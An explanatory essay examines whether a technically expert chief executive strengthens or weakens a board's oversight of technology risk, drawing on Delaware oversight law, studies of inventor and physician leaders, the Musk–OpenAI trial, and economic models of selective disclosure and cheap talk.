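# Board oversight of technology risk when the chief executive is technically expert

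## What does a board do about technology risk, and who counts as a technical chief executive?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to direct the company and choose its chief executive. Board oversight of risk means that the directors find out what risks the company runs, question management about them and step in when needed. Technology risk is the chance that a company's product or technical systems cause serious harm to users, the public or the company itself. Examples include an airliner with a faulty control system and an AI model that can help a stranger break into a bank's computers.

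Directors are meant to check the chief executive, but they often rely on the chief executive to tell them what the technology risks are. If that person is also a scientist or engineer in the company's own field, the board's oversight could be stronger or weaker. A technically expert chief executive may spot dangers that a manager from finance would miss, and can explain them. But the directors know far less than such a chief executive, and may struggle to judge whether a confident answer is sound. Hardly any research has tested the question directly. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from economic theory, studies of expert managers, accident inquiries, and the short history of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

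### The board's tools

Most large American companies register in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the management "or under the direction" of its board. In a large company, the chief executive and the other officers run the business under the board's direction. The directors meet several times a year, and most have other work. Many are independent directors, meaning that they are not employees and have no material tie to the company or its managers.

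A board can set up a committee to follow the risks of a technology, and under the Code that committee may exercise nearly all of the full board's powers. The board can also require regular reports and question the people who bring them. And it can replace the chief executive. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to directors' duties, counts hiring and firing executive officers among the board's ordinary business decisions.

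Boards use these tools unevenly. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (2026) cites one survey in which only 26% of respondents discussed AI at every board meeting, and another in which 27% had written AI governance into their committees' charters. Neither figure measures whether anyone understood the risk. The article, written by four people who advise boards, also describes boards that leave AI to the chief technology officer and receive "a sanitized two-page update once a quarter".

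Regular discussion does not solve the problem either. *Risk as the language of the boardroom, not a compliance ritual* (Fernandes, 2026) describes a board that arrives prepared and asks plenty of questions about a large technology investment, nearly all of them about cost and schedule. Nobody asks whether it is the right technology or what dependencies the company is taking on. This is one professor's observation, and he does not say how common the pattern is, but it is easy to believe because directors ask about what they know how to judge.

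### Why directors depend on management

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the classic account of the split between boards and managers, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a business decision into four steps. Someone proposes it, someone approves it, someone carries it out, and someone measures the results and rewards or penalises the people responsible. They call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and measuring "decision control". When an AI company releases a model, its engineers and chief executive manage the decision, and the board, at least on paper, controls it. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations separate the two functions wherever managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their choices, because organisations that fail to do so tend not to survive.

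The difficulty is what they call specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. An engineer who has watched a system fail in testing a hundred times knows things about it that a slide will not convey. That is a good reason to let the engineer make the proposals, but it also means that whoever approves them decides with less of that knowledge. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party, here the chief executive, knows more that bears on the decision than the other, the board.

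Fama and Jensen's remedy was to bring the knowledge into the boardroom. They expected several top managers to sit on the board and be its most influential members, since each could inform the others about what colleagues were doing. They also expected the board to seek out lower-level managers, and outside directors to arbitrate when the insiders disagreed. American boards have since moved toward outside directors. Stock exchange rules now require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and often the chief executive is the only manager with a seat. This gives the board more distance from management, but it loses the rival insiders who might have contradicted the chief executive's account.

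Another part of Fama and Jensen's theory applies to founders. When one or a few people have the relevant knowledge, Fama and Jensen think it efficient for them to both manage and control decisions, provided that they also own most of the company and so have their own money at risk, which keeps them careful. This safeguard is incomplete for technology risk, because the passengers on an aircraft or the victims of a cyberattack own no shares, and an owner's losses may be small compared with theirs. Fama and Jensen were writing about protecting investors. They offer a theory of why certain arrangements last but don't measure how well any board oversees safety.

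### What Delaware law asks of directors

The law sets a fairly low minimum for this oversight. The Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting central risks, and to respond to warnings. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera explains that directors can breach this duty either by failing to put any reporting system in place or by consciously failing to monitor the one they have. Both require bad faith, so an honest board that misses a danger has not breached the duty.

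In the leading modern case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court about Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had carried the bacterium listeria and killed three people. According to the shareholder's complaint, the company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten more in 2014. The board's 2014 minutes mention none of them, though they do record that an outside sanitation audit "went well". On February 19, 2015, swabs from the Texas plant tested positive, and the board met that same day without discussing listeria. The company began its first recall four days later.

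Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that makes one product. Yet Blue Bell allegedly had no board committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports. The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants and that management received the results, but to the court this showed only what management knew. The court let the suit go ahead without finding the directors liable, so the facts remain allegations. If they are true, they are a clear example of filtering, since the directors heard about the good audit but not the bad tests. Filtering means choosing which facts reach the board and how they are framed, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Concealment is narrower and means that someone knowingly withholds or distorts information that the board would want. We cannot tell from the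 minutes alone which of the two happened at Blue Bell.

A board with a working system of reports is in a much safer position, as Boeing's directors found when a judge dismissed a suit against them in August 2026 (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). Caremark claims very rarely go to trial. The first such trial of a public company's director may have been in July 2025, in a suit by Meta shareholders (Yehonatan Shiman, *duty of oversight* page, CLS Blue Sky Blog). As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over a failure to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

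Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code bears more directly on expert chief executives. Under this section, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees, or from other advisers the company has chosen with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within that person's "professional or expert competence". In *Board Oversight of AI*, the lawyers Gesser, Juergens and Regner doubt that most boards need their own AI expert, and advise that directors can look to a chief technology officer or someone similar for updates on AI and its risks. The same reasoning covers a chief executive with a research career in the field. It covers that person best, because directors would not have to explain why they thought a distinguished scientist competent to judge the safety of a neural network, as they might with a former salesman.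 The protection is therefore easiest to claim in companies where directors are least able to check what they are told.

A board's reliance on its executives has limits, which the courts set in cases about money. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985, the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They had no documents and relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had not read the agreement. The court found the directors grossly negligent. A report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", the judges wrote, and a few questions would have exposed the weakness of this one. Van Gorkom had suggested the $55 himself, based on calculations of whether a buyer could finance the purchase with debt, not what the company was worth. Nobody asked the finance chief, who was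 in the room, how he had arrived at his own price range.

Experienced business people could have thought of those questions. They might not know what to ask about a test for dangerous abilities in an AI model, and a court might well forgive them for that. *Brehm v. Eisner*, a 2000 Delaware Supreme Court decision about an executive's severance pay at Disney, lists examples of what shareholders must show to overcome the protection directors get for relying on an expert. Shareholders could show that the directors did not rely on the expert or did so in bad faith, that they had no reasonable ground to think the advice was within the expert's competence, or that they chose the expert carelessly. They could also show that the board missed something so obvious that no advice could excuse it, or that the decision amounted to waste or fraud. A plausible but mistaken briefing from a credentialed chief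 executive does not fit easily into any of these categories.

Matera warns that a board that delegates the whole subject and never reconsiders its reliance may lose the protection. Even then, many directors would owe no damages for carelessness alone, because Delaware lets companies waive them in their charters. A board can follow all of these rules without understanding the risk.

### Four meanings of "technically expert"

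Here, a technically expert chief executive is one who has done research, engineering or invention in the company's core technology and can judge technical work directly. This is hard to observe from outside, so people tend to rely on a more visible proxy.

A degree shows training, but that training may be thirty years old or in another subject. A patent is better evidence of invention, but it is a poor measure in AI, where researchers often publish their ideas or keep them secret. Hands-on research or engineering experience comes closest to the definition, but it becomes outdated once the person moves into management. Founding the company is good evidence of a chief executive's authority, and often of ownership, but it does not establish technical expertise, because a founder may have supplied the money or the sales talent and left the science to others.

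Researchers who want a sample of several hundred companies have to rely on public records of degrees, patents and founder status to identify technical chief executives. These records seldom show recent hands-on skill, which a board would most like to know about. If companies with expert founders behave differently, the cause may be the founder's knowledge or the founder's control over the board, and the two are difficult to separate.

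The leaders of the best-known frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, show how much the choice of measure matters. A study that looked only for computing degrees would miss Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has no degree in computer science. The encyclopedia entry *Dario Amodei* lists a bachelor's degree in physics from Stanford and a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton, on the electrical activity of neural circuits. He learned AI on the job at Baidu, Google and OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that he and his sister Daniela then led the group of seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021.

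Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind qualifies as a technical chief executive on almost any measure. He studied computer science at Cambridge, took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. He is still an awkward case because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so the board that matters most oversees his boss.

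Elon Musk is the founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX. The company's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, covers both satellite internet and the Grok family of AI models. Musk has a physics degree and long experience of rocket engineering, but his record in AI is mainly that of a founder and backer of laboratories. He may therefore count as technically expert in the company's space business but not in its AI business, while the same directors oversee both.

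Sam Altman of OpenAI left Stanford's computer science course without a degree, started a location-sharing company, ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He has not worked as an AI researcher. He is the least technical of the four by the definition used here, although his clash with his board in 2023 is the most famous of its kind. Altman knew things the directors did not because he ran the company, and any chief executive can have that kind of advantage without being a scientist.

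### Seeing, hearing and acting

Asking whether a technical chief executive makes oversight stronger runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Technical knowledge should help a chief executive recognize a risk, and most research on expert chief executives bears on this point, if it bears on oversight at all. But the board also has to hear about the risk. At Blue Bell, if the complaint is right, managers had the test results for two years and the directors had almost nothing, so a chief executive who was better at recognizing risks would not have helped. Expertise could make a chief executive's warnings clearer, or it could make omissions harder for the board to notice.

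A board can act on what it hears by dismissing the chief executive, but that power is weaker if the directors believe nobody else can run the technology. It is weaker still if the chief executive controls the shareholders' votes, because under the Delaware Code the holders of a majority of shares can usually remove the directors, with or without cause.

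## How can a chief executive's technical knowledge help the board?

Directors who rely on the chief executive to report technology risks have good reason to want one who understands the technology. Suppose an AI company is testing a new model, and the latest version scores much higher on a set of hacking tasks than the one before. A chief executive who has trained such models may see at once that the increase matters, while one with a sales background may need someone to explain it, and the company may have announced a release date by then.

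A technically expert chief executive is also harder for subordinates to mislead. The people who built a model usually want to release it, and they may report that it passed a test that was too short to reveal much. A chief executive who has run such tests knows to ask how many attempts the testers gave the model and whether they tested the version that customers will get. Bad news is then more likely to reach the top of the company.

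A technically expert chief executive can explain a risk to the board accurately, answer follow-up questions and say what the company does not know. Directors need to know how likely the harm is, how bad it could be and how sure the engineers are. A chief executive who is repeating someone else's briefing can easily turn "we found no problem in this test" into "there is no problem", and will struggle with follow-up questions.

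A technically expert chief executive also cannot credibly plead ignorance after an accident. One from finance can say, perhaps truthfully, that the engineers never made the danger clear, but that excuse is much weaker from someone who used to do the engineers' job. An expert who expects to be questioned has a reason to warn the board in advance, and keeping silent about a danger looks more suspicious in an expert than in a layman.

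Management researchers make a more general version of this argument, called the theory of expert leadership. As Mohmad, Lee and Bakit (2024) explain it in *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds*, organisations perform better under leaders who understand the core business deeply. The ideal leader combines knowledge of the work, long experience in the industry and management ability. The theory concerns the organisation's performance and does not address what the leader tells a board.

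### Inventors in charge

Most research on technically expert chief executives measures innovation. *Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2020) found that about one in five American high-technology companies was led by an inventor, defined as anyone with at least one patent in their own name. *Companies led by inventors produce better innovations* (Islam and Zein, 2019) describes how they traced the patents of 935 chief executives, then compared companies in the same industry, at a similar stage of life and with similar research spending, over 17 years from 1992.

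In a draft of *Inventor CEOs*, Islam and Zein (2018) calculate that a company led by an inventor applied for about 35% more patents the following year than a comparable company, and that its patents drew about 40% more citations. The effect was more than twice as large for chief executives whose own patents had been influential.

The advantage was also strongest in the classes of technology where the chief executive had personally patented. In a later summary of *Inventor CEOs*, Islam and Zein report 36% more patents in those classes, each worth an average of $10.6 million more than the company's patents in other classes. Their 2018 draft gave figures of 22% and $549,000. Because the revision is so large, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Still, the pattern suggests that the benefit comes from knowledge of a particular technology. It held up when Islam and Zein accounted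 for whether the chief executive was a founder or had a science degree, so neither a founder's power nor the degree seems to explain it.

Innovative companies may prefer to hire inventors. To account for this, Islam and Zein looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company performance, typically health. They found 77 such departures among 372 changes of chief executive, and in 15 of them a non-inventor replaced an inventor. After those 15 changes, patenting fell relative to 26 similar companies where one non-inventor replaced another. The test is sensible, but 15 departures is a very small sample, and the boards still chose the successors.

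They also found that inventors were more likely than other chief executives to buy high-technology companies that outsiders find difficult to value, and that the buyer's share price responded better when they did. Sellers of unproven technology have good reason to exaggerate, so we would expect this result if inventors could see through a sales pitch. But the share price response measures investors' opinion of the deal, and the finding may not extend to exaggeration by a chief executive's own subordinates.

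Cummings and Knott (2018), in *Outside CEOs and innovation*, studied whether hiring chief executives from outside the company could help explain a 65% fall in the productivity of companies' research and development. Chief technology officers had told them in interviews that a new chief executive would soon start to treat research as an expense instead of an investment. In a large sample, research productivity declined under outsiders relative to insiders, and the decline was larger in research-heavy companies and where the outsider's experience was more remote from the business. Cummings and Knott infer that the outsiders lacked technical expertise, but they did not measure expertise, and outsiders also lack colleagues in the company and knowledge of how it works. A chief executive who sees research only as a cost might well see safety testing the same way, though the study did not cover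 that.

Good governance may make an expert chief executive more valuable, at least where the aim is to invent things. Lin, Patel and Oghazi (2021), in *The value of managerial ability and general ability for inventor CEOs*, found that chief executives who were inventors spurred more innovation at better-governed companies. The finding applies only to inventors with high "general ability", roughly the breadth of their career experience.

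Researchers disagree about what kind of innovation inventor chief executives favour. In *Inventor CEOs and Firm Innovation*, Bostan and Mian (2018) found that these executives' companies produce more highly cited patents and also more uncited ones, and concluded that the executives explore new technologies and tolerate failure. Mays Business School's *The Innovation Paradox* (2025) summarises a study of S&P 1500 companies from 1994 to 2010, which found that chief executives who were still patenting steered their companies towards refining existing technology.

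None of these studies measured risk or board oversight. A company can file more patents while its products become more dangerous, and the tolerance for failure that helps a laboratory would be alarming at an aircraft manufacturer. The studies do make it plausible that hands-on experience changes how a chief executive judges technical work, and the argument that a chief executive's technical knowledge helps the board depends on this.

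### Breaches, patients and recalls

Data breaches are more relevant here because they harm people outside the company. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executive had expertise in information technology.

Four years earlier the same researchers had found the opposite in a conference paper, *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (2017). It covered 127 reported breaches at S&P 1500 companies between 2005 and 2013. Companies whose chief executive was an IT expert had about 1.7 times the odds of reporting a breach. The evidence was thin, since only about a dozen of the breaches happened under such chief executives and the result met only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance. The paper also counted anyone with a computing degree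 or a past job in IT as an expert, which takes much less expertise than building a company's core technology.

Haislip and colleagues had predicted the 2017 result, reasoning that an expert chief executive would detect and report breaches that others miss. They took the lower number of reported breaches under finance chiefs with IT expertise as a sign of prevention. Both more and fewer reported breaches can therefore be read as evidence that expertise helps, which makes the claim hard to test. The later study covers a longer period and deserves more weight, but it still relies on reported breaches, which depend both on how often intruders get in and on how often the company notices and says so. A board faces the same problem if a new technical chief executive brings it more bad news than the last one did, since the company may be in more danger or may just be reporting more honestly.

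Studies of hospitals have larger samples, and the expert chief executives in them are doctors. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, studied the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of the digestive disorder hospitals and 37 of the heart hospitals. Their hospitals scored 8 to 9 points higher than the others on the ranking's 100-point quality scale, a considerable gap given that the average cancer hospital in the group scored 28.

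Goodall cautions that this does not prove doctors are better leaders, since the best hospitals may seek out doctors to run them. The scale is also poorly suited to measuring safety. Death rates account for about a third of it and a patient-safety index for only 5%, while another large part depends on a survey of doctors about hospitals' reputations.

*Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) used a measure much closer to technology risk, the safety grades that the non-profit Leapfrog Group gives to hospitals. Doctors led 166 of the 1,824 graded hospitals. In spring 2019, 34% of the doctor-led hospitals got an A, against 33% of the others. After adjusting for hospital ownership, See and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either the spring or autumn grades, though their estimates leave room for a modest benefit from having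 a doctor in charge.

Razick, Monroe and colleagues (2024) found much the same for academic hospitals in *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact*. Among the 148 hospitals with grades, 29% of those led by doctors had an A (17 of 59), compared with 28% of those led by others (25 of 89). They suggest that a hospital may be too big and complicated for one person's expertise to matter much, or that chief executives without medical training may get what they need by consulting the doctors in their management teams.

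Reviews of this research are more favourable to doctors. An earlier one, *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, reports that all but one of the studies it covers strongly support the view that having clinicians in leadership roles improves quality of care. Mohmad and colleagues found eight studies that compared medical leaders with others. Four favoured the medical leaders, one favoured the others, and three were mixed or found no difference. The one unfavourable study ranked hospitals by their presence on the web, so it is very weak evidence against doctors. But all eight compared hospitals at a single point in time, so they don't solve Goodall's problem of who hires whom.

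*How does CEO background affect stock market returns around product recall announcements*, by Martins and Pires, examines 2,576 recalls in the American car industry between 2010 and 2021. Share prices fell less when the chief executive was a specialist in the company's core business. When the recall was severe, however, they fell more under a specialist. Martins and Pires attribute this to surprise, since investors had not expected such a failure from an expert. The study measures investors' reactions, not whether specialists make safer cars, but it suggests that outsiders hold experts to a higher standard when something goes badly wrong.

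The evidence on whether a chief executive's technical expertise reduces harm is weaker than the evidence on patents. Studies of security breaches contradict each other, and hospitals run by doctors get about the same safety grades as other hospitals.

### A test of fitness at OpenAI

People who build AI have sometimes treated technical knowledge as a qualification to lead. The subject came up in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went to trial in a federal court in California. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early donor, accused the defendants of betraying its non-profit purpose, so his own competence was a side issue.

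Jurors heard that Musk lacked the technical competence to oversee the development of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Brockman testified that almost a decade earlier, Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better, as Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports. Brockman said this made the other founders doubt that Musk had the patience to run the company.

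If Brockman's account is right, Musk failed to see what a crude system might become. The same mistake could lead someone to dismiss an early sign of danger. The story also fits Islam and Zein's finding that expertise works best in its own field, because Musk had plenty of engineering experience, but it was with rockets.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety and OpenAI as a company consumed by profit, and that OpenAI replied that he had accepted a for-profit company when he thought he could control it. Musk had put in about $38 million and said he lost confidence that Altman would keep OpenAI a non-profit, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Musk's argument is about motives, and it has some force because a leader who has never trained a model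 can take seriously a danger that a brilliant researcher ignores.

Elon Musk admitted in testimony at the OpenAI trial that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although his own AI company issues them (*Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*). These cards describe a model's risks and how its developer tested for them. A chief executive who does not recognise the term would have trouble explaining one to a board.

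KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The ruling did not settle whether Musk had been fit to run an AI company. Brockman was a defendant and had an obvious interest in making Musk look unfit.

Brockman's own evidence also suggests that technical knowledge was not decisive. He said that he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading scientist, had been willing to accept Musk as chief executive with a majority stake. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* quotes him as saying that they could not accept "unilateral total control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work). The two could apparently accept a chief executive who didn't know the field, as long as someone could overrule him. The job eventually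 went to Altman, who was not an AI researcher either.

### How much of this reaches the board?

A technically expert chief executive can manage better by spotting hazards early and recognizing when subordinates are being misleading. This can make a company safer even if its directors learn nothing new, because the chief executive fixes problems that would otherwise have grown. A board should welcome that, but it is not oversight, because the directors still hear only what the chief executive chooses to tell them.

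The company may also be able to get these benefits from someone else. Haislip and colleagues (2021) found fewer breaches of every type they examined at companies with a chief information officer on the top management team. *Supply chain in the C suite* (Cotta, 2021) found fewer product recalls at companies with a supply-chain chief among their top managers. Neither study proves that the specialist was the cause. But an expert other than the chief executive gives the board a second person to ask who understands the technology and may disagree with the chief executive. This restores a little of what Fama and Jensen hoped to get from having several managers on the board.

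Only the ability to explain risk accurately helps directors directly while there is still time to act, but this part of the argument has the least evidence. The studies of patents, breaches, hospitals and recalls compare what happened to companies. None recorded what a chief executive told the directors or whether the directors understood it. Haislip and colleagues' 2017 paper comes fairly close, because it also looked at boards with a technology committee. Companies that had both such a committee and an IT expert as chief executive reported no breaches in 15 company-years, which Haislip and colleagues took as some evidence that the combination prevents breaches. However, companies in the sample reported a breach in only about 1.3% of company-years, so 15 company-years without one would be likely anyway.

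There is slightly better evidence that a board can influence an expert chief executive. In the study that Mays Business School describes, chief executives who were inventors had a weaker preference for refining existing technology when their directors had experience of a wider range of industries. Those directors presumably knew less about the technology than the chief executive, but they may still have widened the discussion. This influence was on research strategy, however, and it may be harder to challenge an expert who says a product is safe.

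A technically expert chief executive cannot plead ignorance of a technical risk, which gives him a reason to tell the board about it. That reason is stronger when someone is likely to find out later what he knew. Many risks never lead to accidents, and then nobody investigates what he knew. Even after an accident, an expert can say that he examined the evidence himself and judged the risk acceptable, a defence that a layman lacks. This is difficult to disprove because experts do make honest mistakes about their own technology.

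## How can technical knowledge help a chief executive hide risk?

A chief executive can conceal a bad test result only if they understand it, so one with technical knowledge has more to conceal. They may also be better at concealing it. Someone who has built AI models knows which results would alarm a layman and can describe a failure accurately but in dull language.

Chief executives may well be tempted to hide risk. They often want to release a product sooner than a cautious board would, and they get much of the credit when it sells. Since around 1980, economists have studied situations like this with models in which one person has information, another makes the decision, and their interests differ somewhat. These models show what each person would do if both pursued their own interests and reasoned correctly. They are useful for working out when a chief executive's knowledge would reach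 the board, but they are not evidence of what real chief executives do, and several of the best known are about shops and stock markets.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of these models into two groups: those in which the speaker can hold evidence back but cannot lie about it, and those in which nobody can check what the speaker says. A briefing on technology risk usually contains both statements that can be checked and statements that cannot. Directors can ask to see a test report, but they may have to take the chief executive's word that the test was hard enough.

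### When directors can check the evidence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He cannot put a false number on the label, because the buyer will count the apples later. If he leaves the label blank, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a label reading "at least six" means exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being silent or vague, so he may as well state the number.

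Suppose the directors know that the chief executive has a new AI model's score on a safety test, and they can check it. If the chief executive says only that the model passed, they should assume that it barely passed, and if the chief executive says nothing, they should assume the worst possible score. A chief executive with a poor score would then report it, to keep them from assuming a worse one. Technical knowledge does no harm in this case, because whatever the chief executive learns reaches the board.

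Grossman assumes that the facts take almost no effort to explain or verify. He gives the example of a doctor for whom this fails, because explaining his contribution to the study of ulcers might mean giving the patient four years of medical school. The doctor can easily say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient cannot check it. A technically expert chief executive is often in the same position. Directors can easily check the claim that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, but it is harder for them to check that those were the right 100 requests to try. They need to know whether both claims are true.

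Grossman considers how sellers can use warranties to back claims that nobody can check in advance. A carmaker that cannot prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, and in his model buyers distrust any seller who offers less than full cover. A board can imitate this by tying the chief executive's pay to the product's safety record. This is a weak substitute for a warranty because few executives could compensate the victims of a major accident, and the penalty comes after the harm.

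Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result as Grossman and explicitly stated another condition, that the buyer must be able to tell when the salesman is withholding information. In effect, the buyer has to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is difficult for a part-time director.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Suppose a laboratory runs 20 safety tests whose scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, and the directors have time to look at three. The best three will average about 0.9, while all 20 average about 0.5. If the laboratory had run only five tests, the best three would average about 0.67.

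A chief executive who knows more ways to measure a system has more flattering results to choose from. Presenting only those results is filtering of the kind alleged at Blue Bell. Every number in the presentation can be true, but directors will think the product safer than it is unless they know how many tests were run and allow for the selection.

### When silence may be innocent

Milgrom suggested modeling concealment by leaving it uncertain how many facts the salesman has, but did not pursue the idea. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses a similar idea to explain why managers do not reveal everything they know about their companies. Because managers sometimes have no information, investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether a manager is ignorant or hiding something, so a manager with bad news can conceal it by staying silent.

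*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version, in which a seller tests a product and the test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one. Buyers cannot tell this silence from an inconclusive test, so they think somewhat better of a bad product than they should.

The following example, which uses invented numbers, applies Dye's reasoning to a chief executive who becomes more knowledgeable. Suppose a product's safety is a number between 0 (most dangerous) and 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. The chief executive learns the number with probability p, which is higher for a technical expert than for a layman. A chief executive who knows the number can show it to the board or say nothing, but cannot fake it. One who doesn't know it can only say nothing. The chief executive wants the board to think the product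 is as safe as possible, and the directors understand all this.

The chief executive will disclose good results and withhold bad ones, so there must be a cut-off between them, which we can call t. At the cut-off, disclosure and silence are equally attractive. This means that t must equal the directors' estimate of safety when they hear nothing. Their estimate averages two possibilities. With probability 1 − p the chief executive knows nothing, and safety is 0.5 on average. With probability pt the chief executive has a result below the cut-off, and safety is t/2 on average. So

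t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt].

With s = √(1 − p), which gets smaller as the chief executive knows more, the cut-off is s/(1 + s). The board hears nothing with probability s, and the chief executive knowingly conceals a result with probability s(1 − s).

| Chance that the chief executive knows the result (p) | Withholds results below | Board hears nothing | Knowing concealment | Share of silences that are concealment |
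|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 9% | 90% |

A better-informed chief executive always leaves the board better informed. When p, the probability that the chief executive knows the result, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the directors become more likely to hear about any result that would already have been disclosed. They also start to hear about results between 0.33 and 0.41, which a less knowledgeable chief executive would have concealed. The average squared error of their estimate falls from 0.057 to 0.037. But knowing concealment also becomes more common, rising from 21% to a peak of 25% at p = 0.75, because the chief executive knows about more bad results. Above p = 0.75, silence looks so suspicious that the chief executive discloses all but the worst results.

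An expert therefore finds it harder than a layman to hide a bad result by staying silent. When p is 0.5, most chief executives who stay silent have no result to report, and when p is 0.99, nine in ten are withholding one. This supports the argument that an expert has more reason to speak up. But as long as p is below 1, the chief executive still withholds results close to zero, which are the most dangerous ones.

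The fall in concealment at high levels of knowledge also depends on safety being a matter of degree. Suppose instead that a product is either safe or disastrous, with a 5% chance of disaster, and that the chief executive knows which with probability p. A chief executive who knows it is safe says so, and one who knows it is disastrous keeps quiet, because leaving the board in doubt is better for them than admitting it. The probability of knowing concealment is therefore 0.05p, which rises steadily with the chief executive's knowledge. The directors still gain from that knowledge if they react to silence. When the chief executive says nothing, the chance of disaster is about 10% if p is 0.5 and 84% if p is 0.99, so a board should be very worried when a real expert is silent about a possible catastrophe.

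### When directors have to take the chief executive's word

Documents cannot settle every judgment about safety. For example, the chief executive may have to judge how likely criminals are to find a way round a safeguard, or whether a strange test result was a fluke. The directors then hear an opinion from someone they know wants to go ahead.

The standard model of this situation comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, the speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel found that the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. As the interests of speaker and listener become closer, the ranges can become narrower and the reports more useful.

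Suppose again that safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The directors want to treat the product as exactly as safe as it is. The chief executive wants them to treat it as 0.1 safer than it is, perhaps because he thinks they are too cautious. If he reported exact numbers, the directors would learn to subtract 0.1, he would learn to add more, and the directors would soon learn nothing from the numbers. But he can still credibly tell them roughly how safe the product is, in this case either that safety is below 0.3 or that it is above 0.3.

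The cut falls at 0.3 because of how the directors respond. They treat the product as if it were at the middle of the range each message covers: 0.15 for the low message and 0.65 for the high one. A chief executive whose product is exactly at 0.3 would like them to act as if it were at 0.4. That is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so either message suits him equally. With a safer product he prefers the high message, and with a more dangerous one he prefers the low message. The directors can therefore believe both messages, but they get the same report about a product at 0.35 as about one at 0.95.

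If the chief executive's bias is b, the cutoff between the low and high messages is ½ − 2b. The low range shrinks as the bias grows, and disappears when the bias reaches 0.25. At that point nothing the chief executive says is credible, so the board learns nothing by asking.

In this model the chief executive already knows exactly how safe the product is, so more expertise would not help. Expertise can even do harm. With a bias of 0.2, a fully informed chief executive can credibly say only whether safety is above or below a cut at 0.1, and the directors' average squared error is about 0.061. Now suppose he knows only whether safety is above or below 0.5. If it is below, his best guess is 0.25, and he would like the directors to act on 0.45. They will act on 0.25 if he tells the truth and on 0.75 if he lies. Because 0.25 is closer to 0.45, he tells the truth, and the directors' average squared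 error falls to about 0.021.

The board's error is about a third as large with the less knowledgeable chief executive as with the expert. The less knowledgeable one reports honestly because he could only lie by a large amount. The expert can recognise a borderline product and shade his report slightly, and because the directors know this, they discount what he says about every product. The example is contrived, but it shows clearly that a chief executive's technical knowledge can weaken the board's information even when nobody can fool the directors on average.

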